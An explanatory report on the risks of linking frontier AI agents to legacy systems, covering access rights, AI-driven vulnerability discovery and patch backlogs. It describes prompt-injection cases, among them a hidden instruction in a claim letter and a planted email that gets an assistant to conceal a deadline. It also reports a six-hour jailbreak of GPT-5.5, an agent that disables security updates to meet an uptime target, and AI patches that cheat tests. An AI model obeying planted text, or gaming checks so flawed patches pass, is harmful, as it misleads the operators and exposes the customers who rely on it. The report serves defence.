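# Security risks of using frontier AI models with legacy enterprise systems, and how to test and deploy them safely

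## Legacy enterprise systems and how AI models are connected to them

A legacy system is old software or hardware that an organisation still uses although it is hard to change and often lacks documentation or a supplier's support. Banks use such systems to clear payments, tax authorities to keep taxpayers' accounts, and insurers to settle claims. Many of these organisations are now connecting them to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. These models can read letters, look up records and fill in forms, which is much of the daily work of the staff who use legacy systems. But the systems' designers generally assumed that the users would be trained employees working at human speed inside the building.

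### What makes a system legacy

A system's age is a poor guide to whether its hardware and software are still supported. *Information Technology* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists the eleven US federal systems most in need of modernisation. A 60-year-old Department of Defense system on the list still had supported hardware and software, while a 23-year-old Department of the Interior system did not.

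The UK government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT* (August 2026) also classes a system as legacy when its continued use creates a persistent, unacceptable burden or risk and nobody can support or secure it effectively or economically any more. A system needs to meet only one of seven criteria: expired supplier support, lapsed contracts, too few people with the skills, failure to meet users' or business needs, unsuitable hardware, failure to meet minimum security standards, or reliance on another legacy system. Read literally, the last criterion would make a new AI agent legacy IT if it cannot work without a legacy mainframe.

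These criteria help a government decide what to replace, but someone deciding whether to connect a model to an old system needs more detail, starting with whether anyone can still repair it. Suppliers usually stop fixing flaws in products they no longer support. Seven of the eleven systems on GAO's list ran with known vulnerabilities, and the Environmental Protection Agency could not remove those in its own system without modernising it. Michael Brunton-Spall, the UK government's deputy chief information security officer, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee (2026) that basic controls are very difficult to add to legacy technology, and that attempts to fix it can cause outages. Part of the reason is that many old programs lack the automatic tests that show, within minutes, whether a change to a well-kept modern program has broken something. Without these tests, a faulty repair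 may go unnoticed until people use the system on the next working day.

Access rights on legacy systems can also be hard to restrict. Programs log in to other programs through service accounts, which belong to a program instead of a person and often have broad, permanent rights. On an old system, several programs may share one account because creating another once seemed too much trouble, and staff may be afraid to change the password in case a program stops working. Permissions also tend to be coarse. An account may have the right to read claims or to update them, but the system may not offer a narrower right, such as changing one particular claim by up to £500. This can prevent an organisation from applying least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs.

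The surrounding network is often flat too, so few internal barriers stop a program on one machine from reaching the others. For its 2025 review, GAO added the ability to support "zero trust" to its scoring of systems. Under this approach, every request must be authorized, even when it comes from inside the network.

Logs with little detail make problems hard to trace. If a log records only an account name and a time, and five programs share the account, an investigator cannot work out which program made a change or on whose behalf. The UK government's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) reports widespread weakness across departments in basics such as monitoring and keeping track of equipment. Organisations also cannot count on experienced staff to supply the missing information from memory. Both Treasury systems on GAO's list run on assembly language and COBOL, a business programming language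 from 1959, and fewer and fewer people can maintain either.

Some actions are irreversible, such as sending a payment to the bank or overwriting a record without keeping the old value. Old systems often worked well enough because a clerk handled a few dozen cases a day and noticed when something on the screen looked wrong. An agent that takes over the clerk's work removes that safeguard, which probably no design document listed.

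### How many there are

Nobody knows how many legacy systems exist, even in governments that have tried to count them. GAO asked 24 large US agencies to name the three systems they most needed to modernise, then scored the 69 systems they named on sixteen attributes. The eleven with the highest scores were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight of them used outdated programming languages, and four had unsupported hardware or software. The review scored only systems that agencies nominated, and GAO describes the full extent of federal legacy IT as unknown. The same agencies planned to spend about $83 billion, or 79% of their IT budgets for fiscal year 2025, on operating and maintaining existing systems, but they do not have to report how much of that goes to legacy technology.

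Replacing legacy systems is slow. Of ten critical systems that GAO identified in 2019, agencies had finished modernising three by February 2025. A bill that House members introduced in April 2026 would require agencies to list every legacy system they use, according to *Modernizing federal enterprise* (2026), a commentary by the IT services company CGI.

*State of digital government review* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimated that 28% of systems in central government departments were legacy systems in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier. British officials quote this figure more than any other. In February 2026 the minister Ian Murray gave it as the share for public sector systems in general, in an answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). But DSIT had found that the share in police forces and hospital trusts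 ranged from 10% to as much as 60–70%.

The count of individual systems is also unreliable. Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn* reported that by January 2025, 28 public bodies had identified 319 legacy systems and rated about a quarter of them "red". The departments assessed their own systems under the UK government's *Guidance on the Legacy IT Risk Assessment Framework*, which multiplies a likelihood score of up to 6 by an impact score of up to 5 and rates a system red if the result is 16 or more. City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems* reported that a single London hospital trust, Guy's and St Thomas', had identified 371 legacy systems of its own. The trust may well have counted smaller systems, but a government-wide figure lower than one trust's is a poor estimate of the total.

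Information has become scarcer since then. DSIT suspended reporting under that framework in 2025 because of the burden on departments. In April, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering a peer for the government, said there was no comprehensive account of how much legacy technology had been removed since January 2026 (Parallel Parliament). Ministers have promised an action plan for a modernisation taskforce by the end of 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

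Banks also have this problem. Alenka Grealish, an analyst at the research firm Celent, described their remaining legacy technology as "messy and likely vulnerable" in American Banker's *'Knock on wood'*. A company about to connect a model should therefore expect gaps in its system inventory. It cannot deliberately keep an agent away from a system it has forgotten, especially on a flat network.

### What an agent is

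On its own, an AI model turns input text into output text and cannot open a file or move money. An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, over many steps, without a person directing each one. It can do this because of the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and safeguards.

The harness works in a loop. It sends the model a task and a description of the available tools, such as "look up a policy" or "propose a payment". The model replies with text. If the text is a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to what the model has read so far, and sends everything back for the next reply. This continues until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit its operators set.

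In that loop, the harness and its tools log in to systems with credentials that somebody gave them, and the model itself does not log in to anything. What a model can do to an old system therefore depends mostly on what those credentials permit. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, puts privileges first among the risks of agents.

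One of its imagined scenarios shows why. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and through it alters contracts and approves payments. The agent has become a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its rights for someone who lacks them. The audit logs look normal because every action came from an account authorised to take it.

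### The usual connections

The tidiest way to connect an agent to an old system is through a programming interface, a fixed set of requests that one program may send to another. If the old system has none, developers can build a layer in front of it that accepts a modern request, logs in and runs the matching transaction. A major advantage is that the model can then perform only the operations the layer offers. But the layer often logs in through a service account, and the old system applies that account's rights no matter who made the request. If a junior clerk asks the agent for a record the clerk may not see, the request reaches the old system from an account that may see everything. Any finer check has to happen earlier, in an access broker, a service between the model and the old system that passes on only permitted requests. The key to the interface also needs protection. The Australian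 Signals Directorate points out that attackers can steal keys that organisations never change, share among several agents or store carelessly, and can then act under a trusted name.

With direct database access, the harness bypasses the application and sends the model's queries straight to the tables where the system keeps its data. Developers like this because it is quick to set up and can answer questions that nobody foresaw. However, the model inherits the database account's rights, often over whole tables, and its queries aren't subject to rules that exist only in the application. For example, if a COBOL program requires two signatures for payments above £10,000, a query that writes directly to the payments table can record a larger payment without them. A read-only account prevents this, but permission to read claims may well still cover every claim by every customer.

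To build a document index, a program copies manuals, letters and emails into a searchable store. The harness fetches relevant passages when the model needs them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model cannot change anything through this kind of search tool, but it can read whatever the copying program could read, which may be everything if the program was set up to miss nothing. Unless the index also stores who may read each document, and the search tool checks this every time, employees can use the model to get the contents of files they could not open themselves. An index may also contain text written by outsiders, which makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone plants text in material a model reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction.

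If a legacy system can only be used through its screen, an agent can operate it as a clerk would. The harness sends the model a picture of the display, or the text on a terminal, and the model replies with clicks and keystrokes. For example, people can apply online for Pension Credit, a British benefit for pensioners on low incomes, but DSIT found that caseworkers then had to re-enter the information into several separate legacy systems. An agent could do this work, but it would need a login for each system. It would then have access to every menu that the login opens, including those unrelated to Pension Credit. If it used a caseworker's login, the logs would not distinguish its work from that person's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider reducing or abolishing repetitive, low-value tasks before giving them to an agent, and copying data between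 screens is a good candidate.

Editing source code is different because the model does not need access to the live system. It reads the old program and proposes changes or a translation into a newer language. DSIT tried AI coding tools on legacy software with Defra, the environment department, and told MPs that the tools did nine months of work in four weeks, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). This is DSIT's account of its own pilot, and it measures speed, which is not the main worry with a program that has no tests.

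The model is formally given a developer's rights to read the code, submit changes and perhaps start a build. In practice it may get more, because a changed program runs with the program's own rights once it goes live. Anyone who can alter a nightly payment program without effective review can do whatever that program can do when it runs the next night. The safeguard is a human reviewer who understands the code, but few people can review COBOL.

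### A hypothetical insurer

A hypothetical insurer keeps its policies and claims on a mainframe, a large central computer that processes transactions in bulk, using COBOL programs from the 1980s. Staff enter changes during the day. At night a batch run, a chain of programs that processes the day's entries unattended, posts the approved payments and sends a file to the bank. The customer website, the reporting tools and the programming interface all log in through one shared service account, which can read every claim and create or alter any payment. The insurer now adds an agent that reads claim letters from customers, garages and doctors, looks up the policy through the programming interface and proposes a payment. A claims handler approves or rejects the proposal before the batch run. Although the agent is only meant to propose payments, it works through an account that can make them, and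 nothing on the mainframe keeps a proposal from becoming a payment, so the harness and the interface have to do that. Because the letters contain medical details and the task involves money, this use falls outside the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work.

### Three routes to harm

Harm can reach the insurer by three routes. One is an outside attack, in which criminals or a hostile state use AI to find a flaw in the mainframe's programs or in the website in front of them. The insurer faces this risk whether or not it deploys a model of its own. Break-ins to mainframes have been rare, but Grealish told American Banker that advanced models can read COBOL and quickly work out how to compromise it.

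Attackers can also manipulate the deployed model. For example, a claimant could add a paragraph to a letter, perhaps in tiny print, telling the agent to treat the claim as already verified and propose the full amount. This requires neither a flaw in the mainframe nor a login, because the letter reaches the agent through the post room and the agent acts with its own access rights.

The remaining route is damage by the model without an attacker. An agent can misread what its operators want, or meet a target in a way they never intended. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which turns off security updates to avoid restarts. The failure at the insurer could be more mundane. An agent told to clear a backlog might submit a payment proposal, find the mainframe slow to confirm it, and submit it again under a new reference. A claims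 handler would see two reasonable payments an hour apart and approve both, and the overnight batch run would send them to the bank.

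## How AI finds flaws in old software faster than they can be repaired

An outside attack on the insurer begins with a flaw in its software. Finding one used to take a skilled person days or weeks of reading code, and AI models now do much of that reading. They can also help with the repair, but somebody still has to confirm the flaw, change the program without breaking anything else, and install the new version on a system that pays claims every night. AI has sped up these steps far less than it has sped up finding flaws, and they were already slow on legacy systems.

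### From a flaw to a working attack

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner forbids. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) distinguishes two skills that people often treat as one. In discovery, a person or a model looks for places where the program fails to check something it should. For example, a program might set aside memory for 40 characters but copy in input of any length, so that the excess overwrites adjacent memory. Exploit development means working out an input that takes advantage of the flaw. Most oversized inputs would only crash the program, but a carefully built one may make it run the attacker's commands.

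An intruder then usually needs several more steps, such as stealing a password from the first machine and using it to reach the payment system. *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), argues that this work suits AI unusually well. Each step produces logs, error messages or code that a model can read, and the attacker learns at once whether the step worked. Defenders can use the same models, but they have to protect every system all the time because an attacker needs only one way in.

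Old code is vulnerable partly because its developers wrote it for a different setting. A program from the 1980s may accept whatever a terminal sends, because the form on the terminal limited what a clerk could type. If developers later add a web interface, strangers can send the program input that no clerk could have typed. Long use doesn't reliably expose such mistakes. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found subtle bugs that had survived for many years in heavily tested software.

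COBOL programs used to have some protection because few attackers could read the language, but AI models can. The insurer's own programs still have some protection because outsiders do not normally have the source code. However, the insurer also runs databases, web servers and code libraries whose source anyone can download, and some of its copies are probably years out of date.

Outdated copies are particularly risky because a patch, an update that repairs a flaw, also reveals the flaw. An attacker can compare the program before and after the patch and find the flaw from what the supplier changed. Installing the patch protects against that attack, but an organisation that cannot install it, perhaps because the new version won't run on its old operating system, may be in more danger than before the supplier published it.

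### What the tests measured

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, measures their attack skills in two ways. The first is a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, the testers plant a vulnerability in each task, and the model must exploit it to retrieve a hidden token. The second is the cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to take over from start to finish. AISI first reported results for seven models on two ranges in March 2026, in *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios*, by Folkerts and colleagues.

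One of the ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A token is a fragment of text, the unit developers use to measure how much a model reads and writes.

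Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations, was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested by May, completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

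AISI reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on the expert tier of the narrow tasks. Aldasoro and colleagues, who also cite AISI, give 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5, so the models' ranking depends on which Mythos Preview figure is used. The expert tier has only eight of the 70 tasks that AISI uses for comparisons over time, so a gap of a few points probably means little. A larger problem for AISI was that its tasks had become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, though each would take an expert eight hours or more.

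Aldasoro and colleagues also estimated that an attempted attack using 100 million tokens would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that AISI paid far less for a range run of that size, about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Part of the gap may come from discounts for text that an agent rereads many times. Both sets of figures are for a single attempt, whether or not it succeeds, and the cheap models mostly stalled in the first half of the range. An attacker who needs to complete the whole attack would have to pay for a more expensive model and for its failed attempts.

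These spring results are already out of date. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the model received this rating because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular set the model 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. In one challenge, Astra used a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database to run commands with the database's own rights. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest tier, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened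 target. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 matches or beats Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. AISI had not listed a range score for either by late October.

Developers try to keep these skills from criminals by restricting access and training models to refuse malicious requests. But The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to find a prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is much harder to trick in this way.

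Developers cannot control open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. AISI found that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. But AISI warns against projecting the gap forward. Its joint assessment with its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a later open model, trailed the leading closed American models.

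AISI also notes that its ranges are easier to attack than real networks because they have no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. A bank's best-protected systems are far better defended, but a flat network around an old mainframe, with shared accounts and sparse logs, may be similar to the networks AISI tested. The tests do not show how well a model would do against the mainframe itself, since an unusual machine running private code poses problems that off-the-shelf software does not.

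### The doubts about Mythos

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers find them. Some security specialists thought the publicity claimed more than the evidence supported. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier wrote that it was simply untrue that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. He also found it suspicious that so few flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding the details.

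Epoch AI's findings in June were more mixed. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. It found no such clear jump in vulnerability discovery. Serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending on the search.

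The best evidence for that suspicion comes from curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in discovery lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. An unnamed person in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said the model also finds more from a less detailed prompt.

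Much of this dispute is about whether Anthropic deserves the credit, which the insurer doesn't need to settle. If Schneier is right that other models are just as good at finding flaws, restricting Mythos protected nobody for long, and attackers have been able to find flaws this way for some time. The finding about exploits matters more to the owner of an old system. Many organisations leave flaws unfixed because they assume that turning them into an attack would take too much effort, and a model that writes exploits easily undermines that assumption.

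### Where repairs stall

Once someone reports a flaw, people triage it, deciding whether it is real and how urgent it is. A developer then writes a patch and runs regression tests, which check that the change hasn't broken anything that worked before. The supplier releases the patch, and every organisation using the product has to test and install it. Suppliers conventionally keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or for around 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, to give users time.

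Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) shows how the numbers shrink between finding flaws and fixing them. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. To check a finding, Anthropic's staff or an outside security firm reproduced the flaw, reassessed its severity and looked for an existing fix, then wrote a report to the maintainers. Some maintainers asked for unchecked findings, and Anthropic had sent 1,129 of these by 22 May. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the totals for all severities on that date. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, made a new count from Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the project.

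| Stage | Anthropic, 22 May: high or critical | Anthropic, 22 May: all severities | Garrity, about five months in: all severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the model | 6,202 | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | not given | not given |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | not given | not given |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | not given | not given |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | about 2,550 |
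| Patched | 75 | 97 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on the dashboard |

The bottom row is about 1% of the top row, but that is not the share of reported flaws that maintainers repaired. Roughly nine in ten findings had not reached a maintainer, because Anthropic and its contractors had not finished checking them. Anthropic calls human triage the step that limits the rate. Many of the reports were also recent in May, and Anthropic said it was probably missing some patches released without a public notice. Serious bugs that were patched took two weeks on average to fix. Still, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs.

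Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also questions the quality of the findings. By then Anthropic had withdrawn 245 of them, more than the ledger listed as fixed. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. VulnCheck sells information for ranking vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in saying that ratings need work, but the gap is large. An organisation that sorted its repairs by the model's severity score would mark nearly everything urgent, so the score would barely help it decide what to fix first.

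Repairs go faster where an organisation controls its own modern code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning and repairing a customer's own code, patched over 2,100 in three weeks. The insurer also owns its COBOL programs, so it doesn't have to wait for a volunteer, but otherwise its position is much worse. At triage, it may have nobody who can tell whether a suspicious passage is a flaw or a rule that a retired colleague wrote deliberately. A repair in one program may change a file that three others read. Regression testing is difficult because the old programs lack tests and the staging environment (a copy of the production system for trying out changes) may be incomplete or missing. Even a finished repair has to wait for a night when the insurer can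 tolerate a failed batch run.

Vendors control the flow of patches for software the insurer buys. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly twenty times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters story that cites the security firm Qualys. Aldasoro and colleagues also found a rise in critical CVEs ("common vulnerabilities and exposures"), which are entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws. They counted about seven a day in 2018–21, ten in 2022–25, and almost twenty after 1 April 2026. They caution that AI does not explain all of the rise, because the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws have grown too.

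### A backlog calculation

A little arithmetic shows how this plays out over a year. Suppose flaws that need a patch reach the insurer at a rate of *a* per week, and its staff install *r* patches per week. Each patch has a probability *p* of breaking something, in which case staff undo it and the flaw goes back in the queue. As long as there is a queue to work on, the backlog changes each week by

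*a* − *r*(1 − *p*)

and the insurer can expect *rp* breakages a week. The numbers that follow are invented.

For example, an insurer that learns of ten flaws a week and can install twelve patches has no backlog. If 2% of its patches break something, it has about eleven breakages a year, mostly small. If AI then triples the number of flaws found to thirty a week, the same team working with the same care falls behind by about eighteen flaws a week and has a backlog of about 950 after a year. If the team patches flaws in the order they arrive, a new flaw then waits about 79 weeks.

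Management now hires contractors and shortens testing. The team installs 36 patches a week, and *p* rises to 5%. The backlog shrinks by only about four patches a week, so clearing it takes more than four years. Breakages rise to about 94 a year, and the chance that a week passes without a breakage falls from 78% to 16%.

Less testing increases both *r* and *p*, so beyond some point hurrying doesn't even reduce the backlog. At 36 patches a week, the backlog starts growing again if more than one in six patches fails, because the team has to undo so many. Even if the contractors kept the failure rate at 2%, the insurer would have about 37 breakages a year, three times as many as before, because it would be installing three times as many patches. A rise in outages is therefore weak evidence that anyone has become careless.

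This simplified model treats all flaws and all breakages as equal. It also assumes that patches fail independently, but a single bad patch to a shared component can break everything that depends on it. On a legacy system, *p* is also hard to estimate in advance because the tests that would reveal it are missing.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, outages hit common Microsoft products, several large American banks and an internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the aviation regulator grounded flights nationwide for about four hours. The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, told a House committee that investigators had no indication of malicious activity in any of these incidents (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said he was "98 percent confident"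 that foreign hackers were not involved.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to maintenance related to PHP, a programming language for websites. The evidence on the bank outages is less direct. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini (2026, *'A failure of implementation'*) that botched patches were linked to the outages at both the banks and the NSA, and the *Washington Sun* reported that bank chief executives had told Congress much the same. Reuters wrote on 18 November that the causes of the disruptions remained unclear, though experts and officials thought hurried patching was probably a major factor.

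Linking the outages to AI, and not just to patching, requires a further inference. In *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, Starks (2026) points out that the administration's witnesses repeatedly blamed patching but did not say that AI had found the flaws. It was mainly members of Congress who made that connection in public. The connection is plausible, because Bank of America had disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Mythos exposed. But a bank can patch thousands of AI-found flaws and still have an outage for some other reason.

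People in the industry gave explanations for the outages that roughly match the calculation. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff were applying so many fixes that they couldn't always test each one fully. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours and change components that everything else depends on. Clayton added that networks combining equipment from different decades are harder to upgrade. Confirming these explanations would require a count of how many patches these organisations installed and how many failed, before and after the rush. Without that count, nobody can tell whether *p* rose or only *r* did. The banks should test more if their testing got worse, but if they only installed more patches, they should ask whether all of them were urgent.

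### Which flaws to patch first

Attackers may have exploited few of these flaws. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck counted about 100,000 CVEs disclosed in 2026 by mid-November, and knew of 1,363 that had been exploited, about 1.4%. If the insurer's 1,560 flaws a year followed the same pattern, attackers would be exploiting about 21 of them somewhere in the world. A team that can install twelve well-tested patches a week could patch those immediately and have nearly all its time left for the rest.

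Patching only the flaws on the exploited list leaves gaps. A flaw joins the list only after someone has been attacked and noticed, and models that write exploits quickly shorten the warning everyone else gets. Attackers can also combine flaws. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two Glasswing partners, both reported that Mythos Preview chained several low-severity bugs into one severe attack. A ranking that scores flaws one at a time can underrate such bugs. The most serious gap for a legacy owner is that the list covers only published software. Nobody will issue a CVE for a mistake in the insurer's own claims program, so a team that patches strictly from the list would never fix it.

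The danger of breakage doesn't usually justify leaving a flaw open for good either. Suppose a breach would cost the insurer £20 million, a bad patch would cost £200,000, and one patch in twenty is bad. The expected cost of patching is then £10,000, so a patch pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a breach by 1 in 2,000. Many flaws that outsiders can reach would meet that test. Representative Jim Himes made the same argument after the outages, conceding that faster patching might cause more of them but calling it vital. The insurer should therefore patch nearly everything eventually and use the ranking to decide the order. Known exploitation should come first, then whether an outsider can reach the flaw, then what an intruder could do from there. A flaw in the public website that leads to the shared service account should be patched before one rated more severe in a program that only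 the night batch runs.

The remaining flaws are those that cannot be patched yet and those in unsupported products that nobody will ever patch. For these the insurer needs compensating controls, which are protections placed around a system that still has the flaw. If the flaw is in a network service that nothing important uses, staff can switch the service off. Otherwise they can block every connection to the mainframe except from the few machines that need it. They can also give the website its own account that reads claims but cannot create payments, and set an alarm for any payment that did not come through a claims handler. Anthropic's general advice to defenders includes secure default settings, a second proof of identity at login and comprehensive logs, because these help whether or not a patch arrives in time.

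A control can also break things, such as a forgotten reporting tool that relied on a blocked connection. But staff can restore a firewall rule in a minute, while undoing a change to a payment program after a night's batch run is much harder. For a fragile system, this is often the best argument for starting with the control. The flaw remains, however, and an attacker who takes over a permitted machine can still exploit it. A temporary block with no owner and no expiry date also tends to become permanent. Someone should test each control by trying the attack it is meant to stop, especially on a flat network, where there may be another route.

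### Patches written by AI

Models can also write patches, which could ease the repair bottleneck, but a patch may keep the program running without fixing the vulnerability. In June 2026, Compagna (2026), of the software security company Endor Labs, tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 real vulnerability-fixing tasks. The model passed the functional tests on 59.8% of the tasks but the security tests on only 19.0%. Compagna also recorded more cheating and more timeouts than with any earlier model, along with four solutions that no model had found before. Endor Labs sells products in this area, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The gap between the two scores is more useful, because it suggests that an organisation that checks only whether the program still works would accept many patches that leave the vulnerability in place.

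An AI-written patch to the claims program therefore needs at least two tests before release. First, staff should reproduce the flaw on a copy of the system, apply the patch, and confirm that the same attack and a few variations on it fail. Second, they should check that everything else still works. The program lacks old tests, but the insurer has years of past batch runs, so staff can put last month's entries through the old program and the patched one and compare the two payment files line by line. Any difference that the repair doesn't explain is a reason to stop. This will miss cases that did not occur last month, such as the year-end run, so the sample should include some of those.

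A model can write the comparison program and propose further tests, but it should not be the only check on its own patch, since any misunderstanding of the old code would probably affect the tests too. Amit Shah, the founder of the software company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". The insurer's reviewer should therefore get the actual change, kept as small as possible, with a list of the programs and files that depend on it and the results of both tests. Before the first night the patched program runs, staff should also rehearse restoring the old version and its data. Restoring the old version will not reverse payments already sent to the bank, so on that first night the insurer might hold the payment file until someone has checked the totals.

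## How outsiders can steer a deployed model through the text it reads

A claimant can plant instructions in a letter to an insurer's AI agent, and patching the mainframe does not prevent this. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the planted text arrives in a letter, web page or file. In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types the instructions. Indirect injection is the bigger worry with legacy systems because organisations often connect models to them to process what outsiders send in.

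### Why models have no firm boundary between instructions and data

Databases once had a similar problem. Careless programs used to build database commands by pasting a website visitor's text into them. A visitor who typed the right characters could end the expected value early and start a new command. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of database commands. They prevent it with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with blanks and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as a value, whatever it contains.

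In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that language models have no equivalent repair. The harness joins the operators' instructions, the user's request and the claimant's letter into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. The harness can put markers around the letter, and developers can train the model to give marked text less authority. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, so they only change what the model is likely to write and don't guarantee the separation that a database engine enforces every time.

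Planted instructions are also hard to recognize because legitimate documents contain requests too. A claim letter may ask the insurer to pay the garage directly or use a new address, and a useful agent has to pass such requests on. A planted instruction to approve the claim can look much the same. To tell them apart, the agent has to know who is entitled to make each decision, which it cannot determine from the letter's wording.

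David C predicts that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, but developers already had a complete fix in those years and mostly failed to use it. Nobody has yet found a complete fix for language models, so prompt injection may not decline in the same way.

### The stages of an attack

An attack on the insurer would begin with planted text. A claimant can put it in a letter, or a garage or doctor's surgery could unknowingly pass on a document that someone else has altered. The text has no effect until the harness gives it to the model. This is certain to happen with letters, because the claims agent reads every one. Text planted in a document index may go unread for months, and the attacker has to write a document that matches questions employees are likely to ask.

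The text a model reads may change its goal, often only slightly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user asking an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted message gets the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking emails as read is a normal part of the job, so a rule against unusual actions would probably not catch this.

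The model then generates a tool call, and the harness runs it with the agent's credentials, so the old system receives a valid request from a trusted account. To steal data, the attacker also needs a channel for sending it out, such as an outgoing email, a web address that the user's browser will contact, or the insurer's reply to the claimant. To change a record, the attacker needs an agent with write access or a person who will approve the change the agent proposes.

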